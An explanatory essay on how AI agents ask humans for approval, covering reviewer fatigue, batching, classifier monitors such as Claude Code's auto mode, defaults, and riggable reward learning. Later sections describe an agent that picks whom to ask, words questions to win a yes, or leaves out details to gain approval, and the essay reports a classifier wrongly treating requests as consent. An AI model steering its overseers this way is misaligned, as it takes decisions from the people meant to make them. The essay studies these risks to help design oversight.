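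Paid testers in the study caught about 17% of dangerous commands at the start and 5% later, which makes the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect look especially doubtful. Even 17% is below the model's minimum catch rate of 20%. The guard can only allow an action or pass it to a reviewer, so if real reviewers were like these testers, no escalation rate could stop more than about 17% of dangerous actions. Giving people questions they can understand, or having something else check the actions too, would then matter more than finding the best rate.

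### Asking less often

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They argue that every remedy for fatigue now in use has a drawback. For example, an "always allow" button quietly widens what the agent may do, and approving everything inside an isolated environment limits the work the agent can do.

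The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for flagging a case. Suppose the detector from the earlier example now catches 80 of the 100 undefined cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Lee then gets 179 questions instead of 590, and 45% of them are about undefined cases. But the assistant also guesses in 15 more undefined cases without asking.

The stricter threshold is worthwhile if Lee becomes attentive enough to make up for the gaps it misses. If he used to answer half of the real questions properly, he dealt with about 48 gaps, and he now needs to answer 60% properly to match that. That seems achievable now that he gets less than a third as many questions, although Yan's participants didn't block more when they had fewer prompts. It would also be hard to check, because gaps that the detector misses don't appear in any log.

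### Batching questions

The assistant could also collect its questions and present them together. If Lee answers them once a day, he can set aside time for them, and the assistant can merge duplicates. Tran has to wait for Lee's daily session, so this only suits questions that aren't urgent.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that avoids much of this delay. The agent works on a staged version of the files, so the originals don't change until the user reviews the result. The agent also sees what each command did and can undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, they mistook the changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts (99%) and needed the user less.

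Staging works only for actions that the system can reverse. An agent can't undo reading a password, so YoloFS asks before letting the agent open sensitive files. Lee's assistant could stage ten drafts for him to check together, but it couldn't take back emails it had already sent.

A large batch is also harder to review. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files. An early mistake can also spoil later work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than everything at the end. It may be best to group the questions for Lee by subject, so that he considers all the Zoom requests together and the travel money requests separately.

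### An automated first reviewer

A second model can check actions first, so that fewer reach a person. Anthropic describes a classifier that does this in two stages. A quick filter, set to block when in doubt, checks each action that might be risky. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
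| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real examples) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but allows more unauthorised actions. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

If a gap detector had the same error rates as the classifier, the 10,000 cases in the earlier example would produce about 123 questions, and 68% of them would be about real gaps. That is a large improvement on 590 questions, with only 16% about real gaps. But the classifier looks for dangerous actions that the user has not authorised, and gaps in a policy may be harder to find.

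In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to clean up a proposed change to a program without saying that the agent may overwrite the code's shared history. If the classifier treats that request as permission to overwrite, it fills a gap in the user's instructions without asking. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

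The user also doesn't always find out when the classifier blocks an action. According to Anthropic, the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. Letting the agent continue after a block avoids many interruptions, but when it finds another way without asking, the user may never learn that her instructions left something open. A first reviewer for policy questions should therefore at least keep a list of the cases it decided, so that Lee can look through it when he has time.

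### Asking about the whole plan

One question about a plan can replace many smaller ones. Before emailing any speakers, the assistant could tell Lee that it intends to let those with long journeys use Zoom and insist that everyone else visit. He can then correct the approach once, in ordinary language. If the high rejection rate for plans does mean that people read them, the planning stage is a good time to ask.

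But a plan only covers problems that the assistant foresees. If nobody has mentioned Zoom yet, it probably won't be in the plan, and the question will come up later anyway. Approving a plan can also make people less watchful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The assistant should therefore ask again if it departs from the plan, which brings back some of the interruptions.

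### Making people show that they understand

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a more demanding kind of approval in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Before an AI system takes an important action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, a person would have to understand the reasons for it and its pros and cons. The system might first have to teach them the background and then quiz them, so that they could no longer approve the action out of habit.

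If each explanation and quiz took five minutes, the 590 questions in the earlier example would take about 49 hours, and even the 95 real ones would take about eight. Schulman therefore limits the idea to important decisions, and he calls it preliminary and deeply flawed. He expects strong pressure to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. He thinks the most serious flaw is that regulators might extend such requirements to protect jobs, much as New York's subway still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

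Another problem is that the system would write both the lesson and the quiz. If it has overlooked that the students want to have lunch with Tran, Lee can get every answer right and still not think of the lunch. The quiz would show that he understood the assistant's account of the decision, but not whether the account left anything out. The quiz also wouldn't help him if he understands everything and still has no view about Zoom.

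### Looking after the people who answer

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI systems slowly erodes the skills people need to supervise them, including critical thinking and knowledge of the task. A night's sleep may restore someone's attention, but not skills she no longer practises. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training to recognise fatigue, rotation between reviewers, and work that maintains people's skills.

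If people take turns answering policy questions, they may fill gaps with different rules. This is less of a problem when they take turns approving payments, because they can all apply the same rule. An organisation could rotate the people who approve single actions and leave policy questions to one person, who would then get far fewer questions. Training might also achieve little if developers who know about the dangers are no more careful than others.

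No remedy will make people read every question, so the system should also limit the harm from answers to questions they haven't read. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure rather than a lasting preference. If Lee says yes to a 60-word question about Zoom within a second, he can't have read it. The assistant could apply that answer to Tran alone, or ask Lee again if the email is hard to take back. Either way, it could ask about a general rule later. Lee already gets too many questions, so the assistant should ask about a rule only if it would affect many people.

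## How defaults decide for the person asked

If Lee approves a question within a second, or never opens it, the outcome depends on choices that somebody else made earlier. These are defaults, meaning outcomes that take effect if the responder does nothing or changes nothing. A default can enter in four places:

- Silence: Lee is ill and doesn't see the question about Tran's Zoom talk. The assistant may leave her without a reply or accept on his behalf.
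- The suggested answer: the question arrives with "Allow Zoom" already ticked or marked as recommended.
- The wording: the assistant describes Tran's request and drafts the rule, so Lee mostly reacts to what it has written.
- The decision to ask: the company behind the assistant changes a setting, and a second model now handles such requests without Lee.

### When nobody answers

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation. At the first level the person does the whole job, and at the tenth the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 to 7 treat silence differently:

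| Level | What the computer does | If Lee is ill for a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | Tran gets no reply |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The acceptance goes out when the veto period ends |
| 7 | Does the whole job and then reports what it did | The acceptance goes out at once |

Which level a designer should choose depends on the cost of getting no answer, which the scale doesn't account for. With the earlier 10% chance of a $50 error, sending the assistant's draft without an answer from Lee costs $5 on average. If leaving Tran without a reply would cost more than that, level 6 is better than level 5. How often Lee answers doesn't affect which level is cheaper, because the two differ only when he doesn't answer.

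A veto period improves on level 7 only if Lee is likely to use it. If he sees seven in ten messages in time and stops every mistake among them, the veto saves $3.50 per email, less than the $5 the delay costs. If each error cost $100, the veto would save $7 per email, more than the delay costs.

These sums apply to one email. If the assistant also took Lee's silence as consent to a rule for ten speakers, the expected loss would be $50. It would be safer to treat silence as consent for Tran's email at most and leave the rule undecided. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since Lee may never have seen the message. The assistant could wait until he has opened it before starting the veto period.

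Coding agents often run with nobody watching, for example overnight. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a script starts Claude Code without choosing a mode, the run begins in manual mode. Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval, unless the developer has supplied a rule or program that approves it. Like a closure rule, this default sets the outcome for cases that nobody has considered.

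A stricter mode called "dontAsk" also denies the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. Refusing to let the agent delete a file leaves the file in place, but if the agent can't ask which of two files the user meant, it keeps working and has to guess or leave that part out. A setting that looks cautious can therefore lead the agent to fill gaps without telling the user.

Claude Code doesn't always treat a missing answer as a refusal, either. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, the software still asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project's folders. In an unattended run, it skips this question and the agent reads the file. This exception is defensible because reading usually does less harm than deleting, but a developer who knows only that unattended runs "deny by default" would not expect it.

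### The suggested answer

People tend to keep whatever is already selected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out design, where people get an option unless they decline it, with an opt-in design, where they get it only if they choose it. On average, the default shifted choices by about two thirds of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

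For the 38 datasets with a yes/no choice, the effect came to about 27 percentage points. If 40 out of 100 organisers would tick an empty box to allow Zoom, an effect of that size means about 67 would leave a pre-ticked box alone.

The effect varies a lot, though. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and reversed in two. Almost all of the variation (98%) reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and less well for environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked whether unpublished studies would lower the average. Their correction raised it to 0.80, but they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results differ this much.

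Defaults had a stronger effect when people took them as advice or as the status quo. An assistant's suggestion could easily come across as both. The assistant has read all the emails, so Lee may think it ticked "Allow Zoom" for a good reason, or that organisers normally allow it.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had more time. A ticked box would then influence Lee most when he is rushing through a long list of questions, which is also when he is least likely to notice that it's wrong.

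None of this research tested policy questions from an AI system. Recent experiments with AI advice come closer, although they mostly study recommendations that people have to actively accept. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited references that don't exist.

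The main comparison covered 129 students. Those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write down a reason accepted 41%. The second group also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%). Requiring a reason helped, but many of the reasons students wrote were superficial.

Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing tools often list many changes and offer to make them all. Users can accept everything with one click, but they have to decide on each item if they want to choose. A third group in the experiment used such a design, but a technical error prevented students from selecting several suggestions, so the study can't show how much effect the "accept all" button has.

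Asking people for their own view first doesn't fully protect them from being swayed by a recommendation. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 participants made a medical diagnosis and then heard a recommendation from an AI voice. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by almost a point on a seven-point scale, while contradiction hardly lowered it. If the assistant recommends what Lee already leans towards, he may become surer of it without learning anything about Zoom talks.

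In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and then received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. After seeing it, 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved in the recommended direction, though they combined the advice with their own judgement rather than simply copying it. Two leading AI models had given substantively different recommendations from the same information, so an employer's choice of model could affect how much risk its employees take.

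AI advice can also hide that someone has no view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In one version of the study, participants could answer or decline each of six questions, and those in the AI group could look up a model's recorded answer. If Lee has never thought about remote talks, a recommendation may lead him to give an answer he would otherwise have postponed.

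Experienced professionals may be harder to influence. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did. They knew their patients and were responsible for the replies. Lee knows his seminar well, so he might treat a drafted email the same way. But he has less experience writing policies, and a short rule gives him less to correct than a long reply does.

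The simplest precaution is to leave every answer unticked and include "I haven't decided" as an option. For a rule that would affect many people, the assistant could also ask Lee to explain the answer in a sentence.

### The wording of the question

Lee often sees a case only as the assistant describes it. Both of these descriptions could be accurate:

- "Prof. Tran can speak by Zoom on November 7, our last open date. Allow remote talks?"
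- "Prof. Tran would rather not travel, so the students would miss lunch with her. Make an exception?"

The first makes a remote talk sound like a normal way to fill a date, and the second makes it sound like a departure from how the seminar works. Lee might agree only to the first, although neither contains anything false.

The draft of the rule has a similar influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with AI suggestions in their text editor. They tended to accept suggestions that matched their general position, or at least didn't contradict it, and one participant described suggestions as "more like a default". Suppose the assistant drafts either "Zoom is allowed" or "Zoom is allowed for journeys of more than four hours". If Tran's journey takes six hours, both drafts fit what Lee thinks about her case, so he may approve whichever one he gets. But only the first draft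 allows Zoom for a speaker who lives an hour away.

The assistant could reduce this influence by showing Tran's own sentence next to its summary, and a narrow rule next to a broad one. Similarly, when Claude Code asks about reading files outside the project, the narrow answers take no more effort than the broad ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can allow or refuse this read and all later ones, or only this one, in which case the software asks again next time.

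### When the assistant gains from one answer

Suppose the developer scores the assistant by how many dates it fills. The assistant then scores higher if Lee allows Zoom, and it also writes the question he answers.

An argument from an online discussion about AI safety gives a reason such a system might want to ask. Suppose an AI is trying to stop global warming but treats any plan that pushes the world into uncharted territory as unacceptable. It finds a plan that would stop global warming but would also push the world into uncharted territory. If it asks its supervisors, they might change its settings to make the plan acceptable, so asking is its best chance of going ahead.

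The AI has a reason to ask, as its designers intended, but it also has a reason to word the question so that people say yes. One proposed solution is to let the AI decide when to ask but not what to say. It would trigger a transfer of raw data about its plan, and people would examine the data with tools for understanding the model's internal workings. They would lose the convenience of a short question, and raw data can be hard to interpret.

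Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal account of the underlying problem. They study an agent that learns what its goal should be while already acting on what it has learned. The process is "riggable" if the agent's own behaviour can change which goal it learns on average. With two possible goals, A and B, an unriggable process requires that

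P(the agent learns A | π) is the same for every π

where π is any way the agent could behave, including whom it asks.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who only wants a high score will ask the mother, and so chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking her takes one point off the score for either career, the child still gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

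They then trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money for a banker to collect, and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step cost 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked anyone treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct one and compared each agent with another that was built to go by her answer alone:

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
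|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each parent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent asks a question even though it already knows the answer, because "banker" becomes its goal only once it has heard the mother say so. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking, because the money still counts for half of 10 as long as nobody has told it. The third process isn't riggable, since the agent can't favour either career, but it still asks the more convenient parent rather than the one whose answer counts.

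All three could happen in Lee's seminar if the assistant gained from filled dates. It might ask Lee, who favours Zoom, rather than his colleague Ana, who prefers visits. If it expected both to refuse, it might ask neither and treat the matter as open. It might also ask whichever organiser usually replies first. Checking the wording of its questions would not reveal any of this, since each question could be fair.

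Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the goal to something that the agent can't affect. An agent could safely maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, but if the reward will be written in an hour's time, the agent could write it itself. The goal could also be tied to what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. For Lee, this would be the rule he would have chosen if somebody without a stake had asked him. Nobody can observe that directly, but a developer could have a separate program choose the responder and write the question. She could also randomly send each organiser one of two wordings and compare the answers. If 70% allow Zoom after one wording and 45% after the other, the answer depends on the wording for at least a quarter of organisers.

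Letting Lee set the policy while the assistant works probably makes the process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues say this is almost certain for any process people can modify as it runs. But this matters only if the assistant gains more from one answer than another. DoubleAgents works by prompting an existing language model, so it has no such score to maximise. The risk would be greater if a developer trained an assistant on how many tasks it completes or how often users approve its proposals, because the training could favour questions that get a yes, even if nobody intended this.

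### When the product stops asking

A company can change what happens when its policy does not cover a case by changing whether its product asks a human at all. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from manual mode to auto mode. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps on these plans would follow the next week. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations with special settings for US health data.

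Users can switch back, and those who had already chosen another default keep it, though they may see a one-time prompt offering to change it. The classifier doesn't fully replace the user, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

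There is a good case for the change, since the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to interrupt people less. It reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. (Those who adopted it may have been more productive anyway.)

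The published tests cover dangerous commands, unrequested harm and resistance to attacks. They don't measure how well the agent handles harmless choices that the user's instructions left open. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them, so the change may reduce policy questions as well as approval prompts.

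If Lee's assistant worked like this, a second model would check the email accepting Tran's Zoom talk, find nothing dangerous, and let the assistant send it. The fallback wouldn't help, because it responds only to repeated blocks. Lee would notice only that he was getting fewer questions, which he might welcome.

### Whether a default takes the decision away

A default can take the decision from the person who was supposed to make it. If Lee would have ended up with "Zoom is allowed" when one box was ticked and "visits only" when the other was, then whoever ticked the box made the decision. The average effect of 27 percentage points shows roughly how often this happens. In a typical study of yes/no choices, the default determined the outcome for at least 27 people in 100. Most of the others would probably have chosen the same either way, so the default didn't take the decision from them.

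A designer who preselects an answer can't defend it with the usual reply that every design has some default. That reply is right about silence, since something has to happen when nobody answers. If the assistant refuses to continue until Lee chooses, Tran waits, and her waiting is the default. The product also has to ask or not ask, and somebody has to word the question, but nobody has to select an answer in advance.

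When a default is unavoidable, the dispute is about who sets it, whether people can see it, and whether anyone can undo the result. Before the first invitation goes out, Lee could decide what the assistant should do if he doesn't answer, for instance send speakers a holding reply after two days. He knows better than the assistant's developer how long a professor will wait. In Claude Code, users and administrators can choose the starting mode, but the company decides how many blocked actions bring back manual approval.

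A default can also return without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, a user can tell Claude Code to wait for her review before it releases a program, and the classifier will then block the release. But the software doesn't store this instruction as a rule. In a long session it may shorten the conversation to save space, which can remove her message and the instruction with it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. In Lee's case, the assistant could label each outcome that came from a default, so that he can tell "Lee allowed Zoom" from "Lee didn't answer".

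The label helps only if he can still change something. He can delete a rule that took effect while he was ill, but he can't easily withdraw an invitation that Tran has accepted. A holding reply is the safer default for emails that are hard to take back.

### Penalty defaults

Contract law has a similar problem, because contracts often don't say what should happen in a particular case. Courts usually fill such a gap with what most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) argued that the law should sometimes choose a default that at least one party dislikes, so that this party speaks up before the gap causes trouble. They called this a penalty default.

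In American sales law, for example, a court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but it won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The buyer and seller can easily write down how many items they want, whereas a court would have to guess. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court didn't make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. That rule gives a customer with an unusually large amount at stake a reason to tell the carrier.

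Lee's assistant could use a penalty default by giving Tran's date to somebody else if Lee doesn't answer by Friday. Lee would probably answer, but if he didn't, Tran would lose the date and could do nothing to prevent it. A penalty also gets people to respond without making them think about their answers. If Lee has 60 questions, each with a deadline, he may click anything to avoid the penalties.

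It may work better to penalise the assistant, which has read the emails and knows what it left out of the question. Lee's approval could cover only what the question mentioned. If the assistant didn't tell him that Tran wants no recording of her talk, his "yes" to Zoom wouldn't authorise it to promise her there will be no recording, and it would have to ask him again.

Claude Code applies a comparable rule to its users. According to Anthropic, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a block. For example, a force-push can overwrite a shared version of the code, so a user who writes "you can force-push" must also name the version.

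A penalty default can still fail if speaking up is worse for the informed party than the penalty. A customer may hide a parcel's value because the carrier would charge more for it. Similarly, an assistant that gains from filled dates might leave out the recording and accept a narrower approval if it expects mentioning the recording to make Lee refuse the talk.
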